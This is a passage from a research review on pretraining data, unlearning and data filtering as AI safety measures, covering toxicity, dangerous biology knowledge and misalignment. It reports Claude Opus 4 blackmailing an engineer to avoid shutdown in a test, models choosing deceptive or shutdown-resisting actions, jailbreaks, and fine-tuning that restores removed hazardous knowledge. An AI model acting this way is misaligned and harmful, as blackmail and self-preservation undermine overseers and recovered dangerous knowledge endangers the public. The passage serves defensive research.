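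Results from a model with a billion parameters, trained on at most 26 billion tokens, are also weak evidence about commercial models. A large model has more room to keep concepts apart, and ordinary web text already contains plenty of abuse, so adding 4chan data might make little difference. The evidence on deliberate attacks is limited too. With strong steering, an automated jailbreak worked on 38.5% of 200 harmful requests for the 4chan model and 46% for the clean one, a gap of 15 requests that could be due to chance. Anyone who downloads the model can leave out the steering, and without it the 4chan model is more toxic than the clean one.

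This experiment is the best argument for leaving toxic text in, but it contradicts the strong belief that post-training makes the choice of pretraining data unimportant. After both models went through the same DPO training, one scored less than half as high as the other for toxicity on Gehman's openings. If the belief were true, they would have scored about the same.

### What later training leaves behind

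Longpre and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning "reduced, but not eliminated" the effects of pretraining choices. Their clearest example is the age of the data. They pretrained four models on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, then fine-tuned and tested them on material from various years. Each year between the pretraining data and the test lowered performance by about 0.4 points on average, even when the fine-tuning data came from the same year as the test. A one-year gap in the fine-tuning data lowered it by 2.8 points, so the age of the fine-tuning data mattered much more. The effect of old pretraining data was close to zero in models with 20 million parameters but clear in those with 1.5 billion.

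In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar effect on safety. They rated web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections and rewritings of those pages. They then gave all the models the same kind of safety training and fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems. Fine-tuning on harmless data like this tends to weaken a model's refusals, and many customers fine-tune models for their own purposes.

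Right after safety training, the models all looked similarly safe. After the mathematics training, the ordinary model complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, nearly four times the earlier share. The other models' results depended on their pretraining data. Each addition below builds on the one before.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages rated 0 | 43.8% |
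| Plus rewritten versions of harmful pages | 33.6% |
| Plus dialogues refusing harmful requests | 25.1% |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

The rewriting kept the information but added context. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. Maini and colleagues also inserted a warning marker into harmful passages during pretraining. When the finished model wrote an answer, a search program dropped the drafts in which the marker was most likely to come next. This reduced the figure to about 8%, compared with about 30% when they introduced the marker only during fine-tuning.

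Maini and colleagues therefore agree with Li, Chen and colleagues that a model shouldn't see only harmless text, but they don't think post-training alone can deal with the rest. But their safer models also saw far more safety material in total, with the rewritten pages alone coming to 100 billion tokens, so some of the benefit may come from the amount of safety training rather than its timing.

A follow-up by several of the same researchers, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), compared models given safety material starting at the beginning of pretraining, after 20% of it, after 60%, or not at all. With ordinary text generation, the base models that started after 20% or 60% were the safest, so earlier isn't always better. The model that saw only harmless pages and no safety material was the least safe. The experiment had no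 model trained on unfiltered text, so this finding doesn't independently support the 43.8% result.

### Do stories about bad AI make AI worse?

Refusing harmful requests is only part of safe behaviour. Developers also worry about misalignment, where a model acts against their intentions, for instance by deceiving them or resisting shutdown. The web contains a lot of writing about AI systems that do such things, from science fiction to safety research. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model trained on such writing learns to expect AIs to behave this way, and then does so itself.

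The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they removed most text about AI. For others, they left the web text alone and added synthetic articles, papers and stories about AI systems facing high-stakes decisions. In some of these documents the AI chose the misaligned action, and in others it considered that action but rejected it. The documents made up about 1% of the data when the researchers added them throughout training. In a version that took less compute, they added a tenth as many in a short extra stage at the end of pretraining.

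The test had 4,174 questions, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action. The table shows how often models chose the misaligned action on the 2,671 questions that had matching synthetic documents.

| Change to the pretraining data | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 35% |
| Removed text about AI | 31% | 31% |
| Added misaligned AI throughout | 51% | 27% |
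| Added misaligned AI at the end | 74% | 46% |
| Added aligned AI throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Added aligned AI at the end | 1% | 15% |

Every model had the same post-training, with more than two million example conversations followed by DPO. Post-training narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from 73 percentage points to 33, which is still large. Adding good examples also worked much better than removing text about AI.

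In the third row, the model given documents about misaligned AI throughout training unexpectedly ended up better than the unmodified one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the behaviour easier to correct, as in the 4chan experiment. But the model had already improved sharply near the end of pretraining, while its training data still included these documents, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Adding the same kind of documents at the end had the opposite effect.

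The synthetic documents closely matched the test, which probably explains some of their success. The benefit still extended to 1,503 questions without matching documents, where adding documents about aligned AI throughout pretraining reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6% before post-training. But general stories about virtuous AI helped much less, and the added documents didn't protect models from becoming broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. The added documents also lowered average scores across ordinary benchmarks by two to four points.

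The test also only asked models to choose between two written options, which is a long way from acting in the world. The post-training focused on misuse rather than misalignment, so more thorough or better-targeted training might have closed the gap. OLMo-3 7B, an open model whose post-training recipe Tice and colleagues largely copied, chose the misaligned action 15% of the time without their documents. There is evidently more than one way to get a low score, though OLMo-3 7B differs in too many ways for a clean comparison.

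### Blackmail in commercial models

In May 2026, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* described a related problem in far more capable models. In a fictional test scenario, Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down in up to 96% of trials. Anthropic had considered whether its post-training was accidentally rewarding such behaviour, or whether the behaviour came from pretraining and post-training had failed to discourage it. It now thinks the second explanation is largely right. Nearly all of its alignment training at the time consisted of ordinary chats, while the test gave the model tools and a task to carry out. According to a passage quoted in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI* (Finn, 2026), Claude treated unfamiliar scenarios as the start of a dramatic story and acted as its pretraining data had led it to expect an AI to act.

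Anthropic fixed the problem without repeating pretraining. Training on good behaviour in similar scenarios reduced misaligned actions only from 22% to 15%, but rewriting the answers to include ethical reasoning brought the rate down to 3%. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended values and stories about admirable AI cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. Anthropic says every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail entirely in this test. So post-training can correct a disposition once developers have noticed it.

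Pretraining isn't always the source of unsafe behaviour, either. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini that had received only supervised fine-tuning. They traced its blackmail largely to the "teacher" model that wrote the example answers. Having a different teacher answer a small set of prompts removed the behaviour, but dropping those prompts did not.

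### Recognising a harm, being able to cause it, and being inclined to

Both sides can be right because training data affects a model in several ways. It can teach the model to recognise a harm, for example by telling an insult from a joke. It can give the model a capability, such as knowing how to grow a pathogen. It can also shape the model's disposition, meaning what it tends to do when it has a choice.

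Removing toxic text from pretraining data can backfire, because a model with only a vague idea of what makes an answer abusive can't easily learn to prefer respectful answers during post-training.

Dangerous capabilities are different, because refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model. This is why filtering held up better than later safeguards in *Deep Ignorance*. A model also does not need the dangerous details to recognise a dangerous request, as Rathi and Radford showed with health questions.

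A model's dispositions depend on both pretraining and post-training. Pretraining gives the model expectations about how an AI behaves, and post-training changes those expectations most reliably in situations like the ones it covers. Small experiments suggest that pretraining data also affects how far misalignment from later fine-tuning spreads. In an artificial task, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) increased the share of one type of answer in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%. With the larger share, misalignment in other areas after narrow fine-tuning on misaligned answers was about 15% instead of 7% on the hardest problems, but hardly differed on the easiest.

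The same document can have more than one of these effects. A 4chan thread teaches a model what abuse looks like, but also makes the model more likely to continue text with abuse. Maini's rewriting is meant to keep the first effect without the second, and it seems to work for racism. It would work less well for a laboratory protocol, because a version that kept the facts would also keep the capability.

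### The verdict

The weak belief, that post-training reduces the effects of bad pretraining data enough that developers can leave some of it in, *held in part*. It has good support for toxic language in small models, and Anthropic's experience suggests that developers can correct a known disposition in large models. The belief doesn't extend to dangerous technical knowledge.

The strong claim that the choice of pretraining data no longer matters for safety turned out to be wrong. In three sets of experiments, models that received the same later training still behaved differently because of their pretraining data. One set came from Li, Chen and colleagues, who made the best case for using toxic text.

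Opinion has also moved towards the view that pretraining has lasting effects, perhaps too far. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites Maini and Sam for the view that behaviours learned in pretraining are harder to remove than those learned later, but neither study compared the two stages using the same amount of material in each. The question is unsettled for dispositions in leading models, because they receive much more post-training than the models in these experiments, including long periods of reinforcement learning. Early evidence from Anthropic suggests that initial differences survive reinforcement learning. The company gave versions of a smaller Claude model different starting data, then trained them all with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, and the versions that started out better aligned remained better aligned.

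## Is knowledge removed from a trained model really gone?

Post-training mostly changes how a model uses its knowledge, while unlearning is supposed to remove the knowledge. If a company found that its finished model contained too much knowledge about viruses, or had memorised a novel the company had no right to copy, unlearning could fix the problem without retraining the model from scratch.

The surest way to remove something is exact unlearning, which means discarding the unwanted data and training a new model on the rest. Bao, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers*, write the goal as

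θ = the parameters that minimise Σ ℓ(θ; *x*), summed over every example *x* in the retained data

where ℓ(θ; *x*) measures how badly a model with parameters θ predicts *x*. The unwanted data appears nowhere in the formula, so it can't have influenced the result. But retraining is expensive. Llama 2 7B, the model that Eldan and Russinovich used for their Harry Potter experiment, took about 184,000 hours of processor time to pretrain. Their method took about one.

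Approximate unlearning methods use less compute by altering the existing parameters to try to get close to the retrained model. Nearly all unlearning research on language models takes this approach because exact guarantees are "usually infeasible" (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026, *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*).

Removing a subject is also a different task from removing a document. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) uses "untraining" for cancelling the influence of particular examples and reserves "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or ability. Listing everything to be removed is possible for a publisher's own novels, but not for all the web pages that taught a model some virology. Even exact unlearning of dangerous knowledge would therefore depend on finding the right documents, and filters have the same problem.

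### Training in reverse

The simplest approximate method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters to reduce the model's loss, which for a passage of *n* words is

loss = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)

where *p*₁ is the probability the model gave to the first word, and so on. Gradient ascent makes the same calculation for the passages that the model should forget, but moves every parameter in the opposite direction:

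new θ = old θ + η × (gradient of the loss on the passages to forget)

Here η is a small number that sets the size of each step. Ordinary training has a minus sign in place of the plus.

The loss has no upper limit. A word the model gives a probability of 0.9 adds 0.1 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6, and at one in a million it adds 13.8. The formula doesn't define when the model has forgotten enough, so the developer has to decide when to stop. When Ataee and Triantafillou applied gradient ascent to Llama 3.1 8B, the model's perplexity on dangerous texts rose by a factor of about 10⁷². Its perplexity on ordinary encyclopedia text also rose about a thousandfold, which means the model was ruined.

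Eldan and Russinovich explain why the damage spreads. Suppose a Harry Potter book contains the sentence "Hello. My name is Harry." Penalising the model for predicting "Harry" mostly makes it forget how people introduce themselves. Most words in the books are predictable from ordinary English, so gradient ascent damages the model's knowledge of English along with its knowledge of the plot.

Later methods are designed to limit the damage. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on text the model should keep. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes training more stable by lowering the probability of the unwanted text relative to what the original model gave it.

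### The Harry Potter claim

Eldan and Russinovich instead gave the model replacement answers. For each word in the books, they tried to estimate what a model not trained on them would have predicted.

They began by training a copy of the model further on the books, until it tended to bring up Harry Potter at the slightest hint. If the copy scored a word higher than the original did, the word was probably specific to the books, so they marked it down:

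generic score = original score − α × max(0, copy's score − original score)

The number α sets how strongly to mark it down. They also used GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to list about 1,500 names and expressions from the books, along with ordinary substitutes such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They put the substitutes into the text and recorded what the original model predicted next. They then combined the two estimates into generic predictions and fine-tuned the model on the real text, with those predictions as the correct answers.

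In the finished model's output, Harry Potter's two best friends were "a talking cat and a dragon". The model's familiarity score, based on 300 prompts about the books, fell from 0.290 to 0.007. Its scores on seven common tests of general ability fell by at most 2.6 percentage points. Eldan and Russinovich wrote that the technique "effectively erases the original text from the model's memory" when a prompt supplies the text's context.

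Eldan and Russinovich's own appendix shows that the model kept some knowledge of Harry Potter. When asked for famous fictional schools, it still listed Hogwarts, and it could still supply the books' insult for people with non-magical parents. They suspected that this knowledge came from sources other than the books, and their method hadn't covered those sources. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024), a reply to their paper, is subtitled "Removing Harry Potter from an LLM is harder than reported". Eldan and Russinovich also suspected that the books were an easy case because they are full of invented names. They weren't sure the method would work on textbooks, which teach ideas in ordinary words.

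### The claim about dangerous knowledge

Li and colleagues took on the harder case in the WMDP paper. Their method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), changes what happens inside the model rather than its predicted words. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer turns every word into a long list of numbers called a representation. RMU picks one layer and trains the model to do two things there:

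forget loss = average of ‖*h*_new(*x*) − *c* · *u*‖² over dangerous text

retain loss = average of ‖*h*_new(*x*) − *h*_old(*x*)‖² over harmless text

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

Here *h*_new(*x*) and *h*_old(*x*) are the representations of a word *x* in the altered and original models, and ‖…‖² is the squared distance between two representations. The vector *u* is a fixed random direction, *c* sets how far to push along it, and α sets the weight given to the harmless text.

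Each training step calculates both losses, one on dangerous text and one on harmless text, and adjusts the parameters in a few layers to reduce their total. Gradually, all dangerous text comes to produce the same meaningless representation, so the later layers get no useful information from it. The representations of harmless text should stay almost unchanged. Unlike gradient ascent, the procedure has a natural end, because the forget loss can't go below zero.

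The first version of the paper called the method CUT and chose the direction less arbitrarily. CUT compared the model's representations of "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at" a subject, and pushed towards the novice to imitate ignorance. RMU's random target only disrupts the model's processing.

Li and colleagues wrote that CUT "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially", and they supported this with two tests. In the first, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to pick the right answers to WMDP questions from the model's internal activity, and the probes did only slightly better than guessing. In the second, they ran an automated jailbreak on each of two questions, one about biology and one about computer security. It succeeded against the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500.

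The jailbreak test used only two questions, and Li and colleagues called it qualitative. On the Center for AI Safety's website, they stated the result more firmly, writing that "even jailbreaking fails to elicit hazardous information". They also wrote that the method reduced scores on the dangerous questions "to random chance", though three of the four scores in the paper were a few points above chance.

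### What the scores can establish

The paper reports results for two models on WMDP and MMLU, the general exam. Random guessing scores 25% on both.

| Model | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B after CUT | 29.3% | 57.0% |
| Zephyr-7B after SSD, a rival method | 55.2% | 41.5% |
| Yi-34B, original | 76.3% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B after CUT | 30.9% | 69.0% |

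Zephyr scored 40.5 points above chance in biology before CUT was applied and 4.3 points above afterward. By that measure, about nine-tenths of the knowledge disappeared. On MMLU, a test of general ability, its margin over chance fell only about 4%, from 33.5 points to 32. SSD was far less selective, lowering Zephyr's general ability by 17 points and its biology score by 10. So CUT didn't lower the biology score just by making the whole model worse.

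A test of general knowledge, such as MMLU, helps show whether unlearning removed only the targeted knowledge or damaged the whole model. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) applied gradient ascent to a model and reduced its biology accuracy from 63.6% to 24.0%, which would look like complete forgetting on its own. But MMLU accuracy also fell, from 57.7% to 26.9%, so the model could barely answer multiple-choice questions on any subject. The paper's own method left the model at 27.3% in biology and 56.5% on MMLU.

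A low biology score with a good MMLU score still doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because the model may have learned to avoid the answers. *Leak@k* (2025) added a fifth option to the biology questions, "Sorry, I don't know the answer". The original model chose it 12.4% of the time, compared with 62.5% after RMU and 94.2% after NPO. A model without the knowledge might also choose that option, so the result doesn't prove that the knowledge was still there, but it does show that the usual four-option test can't distinguish a model that is guessing from one that would decline to answer if given the option.

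The results also vary between experiments. In the null-space paper, RMU reduced MMLU to 23.0%, although Li and colleagues had found almost no loss with an earlier version of the method. Atil and colleagues tried RMU on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using a score that combines forgetting with general ability. RMU clearly improved the score for one model and made almost no difference for the other three. Their own variant did best on three of the models but reduced the fourth to about chance on general questions. A claim that a method works should therefore include the model and settings.

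### Three meanings of "gone"

People mean at least three things when they say that a model has lost some knowledge. The model may no longer produce the material when asked. Its parameters may no longer hold the material, so no prompt, probe or small amount of further training can bring it out. Or the model may now match one that never learned it. Most early evidence concerned the first meaning, while most early claims implied the second. This mismatch had already appeared by 2019 in attempts to remove gender bias from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words.

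Further training is the most revealing test of whether knowledge remains in a model's parameters. Ataee and Triantafillou applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama 3.1 8B, then gave 11 of the resulting models the same modest amount of further training. The models fell into three groups.

Three methods had hardly changed the model, so it had nothing to recover. Gradient ascent and two others had brought the score on dangerous knowledge down to chance but had also badly damaged the model's general ability. Those models regained about one point at most because they were too damaged to benefit from the training, so the small gain doesn't show that the removal was permanent.

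The remaining five methods had reduced dangerous knowledge without ruining the model, but the models treated with them all regained some of it. The model treated with RMU regained 27 percentage points, which seems to be everything it had lost. Ataee and Triantafillou's figures imply that the original model scored about 56% on the dangerous questions and that RMU had lowered that score by about 27 points.

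The comparison did not include a model that had never learned the subject, and such a model might also have improved with the extra training. Still, a modest amount of training is unlikely to teach a subject from scratch to exactly the original level. The result also casts doubt on the early probe tests. Those probes failed to find knowledge after a method closely related to RMU was used, but a simple probe may miss knowledge that a little training can restore.

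### Knowledge that returns after unrelated training

If removed facts return after further training that includes them, the model may simply have learned them again. Their return is harder to explain when the training material doesn't contain them. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, using a model that had learned the biographies of 200 fictional authors from 4,000 questions and answers. They made the model forget ten of these authors, trained it a little further on harmless material, and checked whether it could name them again.

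Yoon and colleagues compared two kinds of training material for reviving forgotten knowledge. One had other facts about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the names of completely different authors, in questions worded like the forgotten ones. The similarly worded questions consistently brought back more of the forgotten names, although researchers had generally assumed that material on the same topic would be the most likely to revive forgotten knowledge. With gradient ascent, at one setting, facts about the forgotten authors revived nothing, while the similarly worded questions revived the names quickly.

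Unlearning seems to have partly suppressed a type of sentence rather than the facts themselves. Once the model began answering such questions again, its old answers returned. The new material didn't contain the names, so a model that had never learned them couldn't have produced them.

Yoon and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment about Harry Potter. Meaningless filler text restored the model's old answers about as well as passages about Harry Potter. The researchers measured recovery by word overlap with the original answers, so some of the apparent recovery may just be a damaged model regaining its fluency. The experiment with fictional authors avoids this problem because it required the author's full name. But the model had learned those names from questions in a few set forms, so the wording may matter less for knowledge learned from millions of varied web pages.

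A customer who fine-tunes a model for ordinary purposes could restore removed knowledge this way without intending to or even noticing. Yoon and colleagues propose rewriting the material to be forgotten in many different forms before unlearning it. In their experiments, this greatly reduced the recovery and made forgetting faster and less harmful to the rest of the model.

### Comparing with a model that never learned it

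With small models and small datasets, researchers can do exact unlearning and check how closely approximate methods match it. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, compared seven methods this way, trying about 2,400 combinations of settings so that no method did worse because its settings were poorly chosen.

In one test, researchers tried to make models forget a set of BBC news articles. They increased the strength of each unlearning method until the model answered questions about the articles as poorly as a model trained without them. By that point, every method had reduced the model's usefulness on other news by at least a third. Stopping the model from reciting the articles word for word was easier, and the researchers' own method, PINT, did so while preserving 91% of the model's usefulness. That might satisfy a publisher worried about copying, but not someone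 worried about the facts in the articles.

An unlearned model's wrong answers can also show an outsider that someone has removed something. In a test with fictional authors, the original model had learned that one author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. A model that never saw this invented a doctor and a military officer. After PINT, the model made the same kind of mistake, inventing an actor and a professor of literature. But the unlearned model in Li and colleagues' jailbreak test wrote gibberish, and *Leak@k* gives an example in which NPO replaced sensitive words with rows of asterisks. A model that had never studied the subject would not write gibberish or asterisks.

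There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that these methods can reach the target. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) shows that when models are trained in several stages, as nearly all chatbots are, two models that go through the same stages in a different order can respond differently to the same unlearning procedure. A method that works only from the material to be forgotten has no information about that order, so it can't produce the retrained model in every case. Developers therefore can't assume that such a method will match retraining, though the result doesn't rule out success in a particular case or methods that use more information about the training.

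### Harmless knowledge that disappeared

The weak form of the expectation requires the rest of the model to keep working. Li and colleagues had already noticed an exception to the MMLU scores that made this look easy. CUT preserved scores in college biology but greatly reduced them in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to what they were removing, which they described as unlearning too much.

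Ataee and Triantafillou found something similar with RMU on Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy fell by 48% on the dangerous questions, relative to the original score, and by 28% on neighbouring subjects, including virology and college biology.

Shkabrii and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment. They invented 1,024 people and taught a model each one's occupation and university subject, then tried to remove the occupations of 256 people but keep their university subjects. Both RMU and PINT reduced accuracy on the occupations to about chance. RMU also reduced accuracy on the university subjects from 99% to 19%, while PINT kept it at 97%. The researchers attribute this drop to RMU pushing everything in the forgotten text towards a single point, so the model can no longer tell the people apart.

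Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage to a model's written answers. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for harmless questions that the original model answered well and the unlearned one didn't. They had a language model write questions using keywords from the dangerous material, so a text about mixing chemicals might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. For 75.2% of these questions, the unlearned models gave answers that another language model rated 1 out of 10, usually because they were incomplete or made no sense.

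They also report a figure of 98.7% for questions on a wider range of topics. They got those questions by training a model to find prompts that would make the unlearned model fail, then keeping the most successful ones. The figure is therefore a poor guide to everyday use, but it does show that such failures exist far from the removed subject. When Ko and colleagues tried to repair the gaps by training on them, new gaps appeared, and it became harder to keep the harmful material out.

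### Methods designed to survive further training

Since 2025, several groups have made resistance to relearning their main goal. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) began by testing a wide range of ideas in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*. Almost all of them made the model forget at first, but further training usually restored the knowledge immediately.

Their explanation is that ordinary unlearning switches off the parts of the model that hold the knowledge. Once inactive, those parts no longer affect the output, so the unlearning program can't identify them to change them further. But they remain in the model, and training can switch them on again.

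MUDMAN therefore practises against an attacker. The program makes a copy of the model and trains the copy on the unwanted subject, which should reactivate anything dormant. It then calculates from the copy what changes would make the model worse at the subject, and applies them to the original. Before doing so, it scales the changes so that they don't fade away as training goes on, and discards any that would harm other abilities:

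change to a parameter = *g*ᵤ if *g*ᵤ and *g*ᵣ have the same sign, and 0 otherwise

Here *g*ᵤ is the change that would help the model forget, and *g*ᵣ is the change that would help it on material it should keep. The rule is meant to prevent the damage that earlier methods caused and then tried to repair with extra training. The rule accounted for most of MUDMAN's advantage.

Measured after unlearning and then relearning, MUDMAN did 40% better than TAR, previously the leading method of this kind. But Sondej and colleagues had simplified TAR to make the comparison cleaner, and their largest model had only about a billion parameters. They allowed general ability to fall by no more than one point on MMLU, but left questions about biology and health out of that check, so the experiment doesn't show how much harmless biology the model lost.

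PINT starts from a different idea. To recite a forgotten sentence, a model's representation of the words so far must contain information about the next word. PINT trains the model to make the two statistically independent on the text to be forgotten, and keeps representations of other text close to the original. Shkabrii and colleagues measure the remaining dependence with a quantity called HSIC, which is zero only when there is none, and prove that

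*E* − *E*₀ ≤ *C* × √HSIC

where *E* is the share of forgotten words the model still predicts correctly, *E*₀ is the share it would get right by luck, and *C* depends on how complicated the model's predictions are. If HSIC falls to zero, the model can't do better than luck on that text. The guarantee covers reciting the text as the model now stands, and doesn't extend to what the model might do after more training.

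PINT also works on a large model. It reduced Llama 3 70B's accuracy on WMDP's computer security questions from 53.0% to 27.6%, while its MMLU score fell by only 0.2 points. When the researchers trained probes to find forgotten words in a smaller model's internal activity, they recovered fewer after PINT than after any rival method. Their main experiments didn't include the test that RMU failed, in which researchers train the model further and check what knowledge returns.

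The most thorough approach is to unlearn first and then train a new model. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) takes a model that has stopped showing some ability and trains a partly randomised copy to imitate its answers. The copy learns the abilities that appear in those answers and has little opportunity to pick up the suppressed one. On small artificial tasks, the strongest version of this method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% as much computation. That is still far more than the single hour of processor time that made unlearning attractive. Selective gradient masking avoids the problem by keeping the knowledge in separate parameters from the start, but a developer can't apply it to an existing model.

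### The verdict

| Method | Stops ordinary answers | Removes the knowledge from the parameters | Matches a model that never learned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Yes, often by ruining the model | No for fictional authors; hard to judge in a ruined model | No |
| RMU | Usually, depending on the model and settings | No | No |
| MUDMAN | Yes, in small models | Makes recovery harder, but complete removal is unproven | Not tested |
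| PINT | Yes | Leaves fewer traces than its rivals, but further training is untested | On some measures |
| Distillation after unlearning | Yes | Largely, on small artificial tasks | Close in resistance to relearning, on the same tasks |

The weak expectation, that ordinary questions would no longer bring out the knowledge while the rest of the model still worked, *held in part*. The better methods can bring scores on dangerous questions close to chance with little loss on general exams, even in a model with 70 billion parameters. But models often lose much more related knowledge than their scores on those exams show.

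The strong expectation, that the knowledge would be gone, *failed* for the 2023 and 2024 methods behind the original claims. It is *unsettled* for the newest methods, because the encouraging results come from small models or from tests that didn't include further training. Li and colleagues argued against relying on filtering partly because an attacker could restore the missing information by fine-tuning. The same objection turned out to apply even more strongly to unlearning, since the information may still be in the model.

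Researchers now word their claims much more carefully. Sondej and colleagues say their work brings the field "closer to the goal of truly irreversible unlearning", and they list further tests that could settle whether MUDMAN removes abilities or only makes them harder to recover. Ataee and Triantafillou say a large internal change is evidence that the model's structure has changed, "not proof that the underlying knowledge was removed". Shkabrii and colleagues, whose results are among the best so far, write that passing current tests "does not prove that the information can never be recovered". They advise developers to also select training data carefully and limit who can use the model.

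## Does knowledge that was filtered out before training stay out?

Unlearning mostly failed because the knowledge stayed in the model, and a little further training could bring it back. Filtering seemed to avoid this problem because the model would never learn the knowledge at all. O'Brien and colleagues hoped that an attacker who got past a filtered model's refusals would find little of use. Their results were encouraging, and the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* (2025) called the work "a major advance".

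Later evidence supports the basic idea. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained small models to predict the next move in chess games. Some models learned how to answer a check (an attack on the king) and then had the skill removed, while others never received any training signal for it. When they trained both groups on replies to check, the models that had never learned the skill needed 5 to 20 times as much data to reach the same level. The difference was even clearer when training resumed *without* replies to check. Models that had unlearned the skill through gradient ascent regained most of it within 12 steps, while those that had never learned it hardly changed.

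A filtered capability can still appear in three ways. Someone can train the model on the missing material, or supply the information in a prompt or through a web search. The model may also work out the missing knowledge from other things it knows. Separately, material that gets past the filter can matter too. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some French from phrases quoted in the English documents it was trained on.

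### Protein models trained without viruses

The most thorough study of further training is about proteins rather than text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns to predict hidden letters in these strings. Biologists use such models to predict how a mutation will change a protein, but the same ability could help someone design a more dangerous virus. Few of these models have safeguards. According to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, 1.4% of notable biological models of other kinds have them, compared with 95% of frontier language models.

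In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, published tests of filtering on models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They used the design of ESM-2, a popular protein model, and trained each model on about 315 billion tokens. The widest of their filters removed all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms, which together made up 4.8% of the dataset. Narrower filters removed only viral proteins, then only those from viruses that infect eukaryotes. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11% of the dataset.

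The researchers measured loss on the hidden amino acids in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms. On non-viral proteins, the filtered models' loss stayed within 0.008 nats of the unfiltered models' at every size, a change of less than 1% in the typical probability of the right answer. On viral proteins, the widest filter raised the 650-million-parameter model's loss by 0.161 nats, which lowers that probability by about 15%. The narrowest filter removed only a fortieth as much data but still raised the loss by 0.102 nats, which lowers the probability by about 10%.

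The narrow filter did so well because most of the effect was on viruses that infect humans, especially retroviruses, the family the unfiltered models predicted best. In the largest model trained without viral proteins, retroviruses accounted for about three-quarters of the measured loss of ability. The average is therefore weak evidence of how well the filter worked for any other family.

Filtering had a larger effect on larger models, mainly because the unfiltered models learned more about viruses as they grew. The researchers also compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered model improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered model on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. In a test of predicting which parts of a folded protein touch, filtering lowered scores on viral proteins at the three largest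 sizes. On non-viral proteins, the two largest filtered models scored slightly higher than their unfiltered counterparts.

This is one of the clearest demonstrations that a filter can weaken a model's knowledge of one subject without weakening its knowledge of related ones. However, the researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and their tests measured skill with viral proteins rather than the ability to cause harm. Training also ended well before the original ESM-2's did, while the effect was still growing, so a longer run might have strengthened it.

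When Maiwald and colleagues trained the filtered models further on the withheld proteins, the models regained nearly all of their lost ability to predict sequences and mutations, using a tiny fraction of the compute needed for pretraining. They concluded that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself, and that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data. Scale AI, working with several universities and safety groups, reached a similar conclusion about filtered DNA models, reporting that they may retain some harmful knowledge.

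### Does recovery get cheaper as models grow?

If filtered knowledge becomes harder to recover as models get larger, filtering could eventually become a strong defence. The studies seem to disagree about whether it does, partly because they measure different things.

| Study | What counts as recovery | How the study expresses the cost | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | Matching an unfiltered model of the same size | Share of pretraining compute | Falls with size |
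| Maiwald and colleagues | Matching an unfiltered model of the same size | Total compute, and share of pretraining tokens | Rises with size |
| Marosi and Antal | Reaching a fixed level of skill | Share of the tokens needed to learn it from scratch | Falls as a model improves |

In Rathi and Radford's study, larger language models were trained on more text, while the protein models were all trained on the same amount of data. This difference affects the share of pretraining that recovery takes, even if recovery follows the same pattern in both. Suppose one model is ten times as large as another, was trained on ten times as much text, and needs twice as many tokens to recover (invented figures). Recovery then takes a fifth as large a share of pretraining. But the larger model needs about ten times as much compute to process each token, so the attacker needs about 20 times as much compute in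 total. Both trends in the table could therefore be true at once.

Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to need fewer tokens to catch up with their unfiltered counterparts. The larger models needed more, because filtering had put them further behind, and this outweighed their faster improvement with each step of further training.

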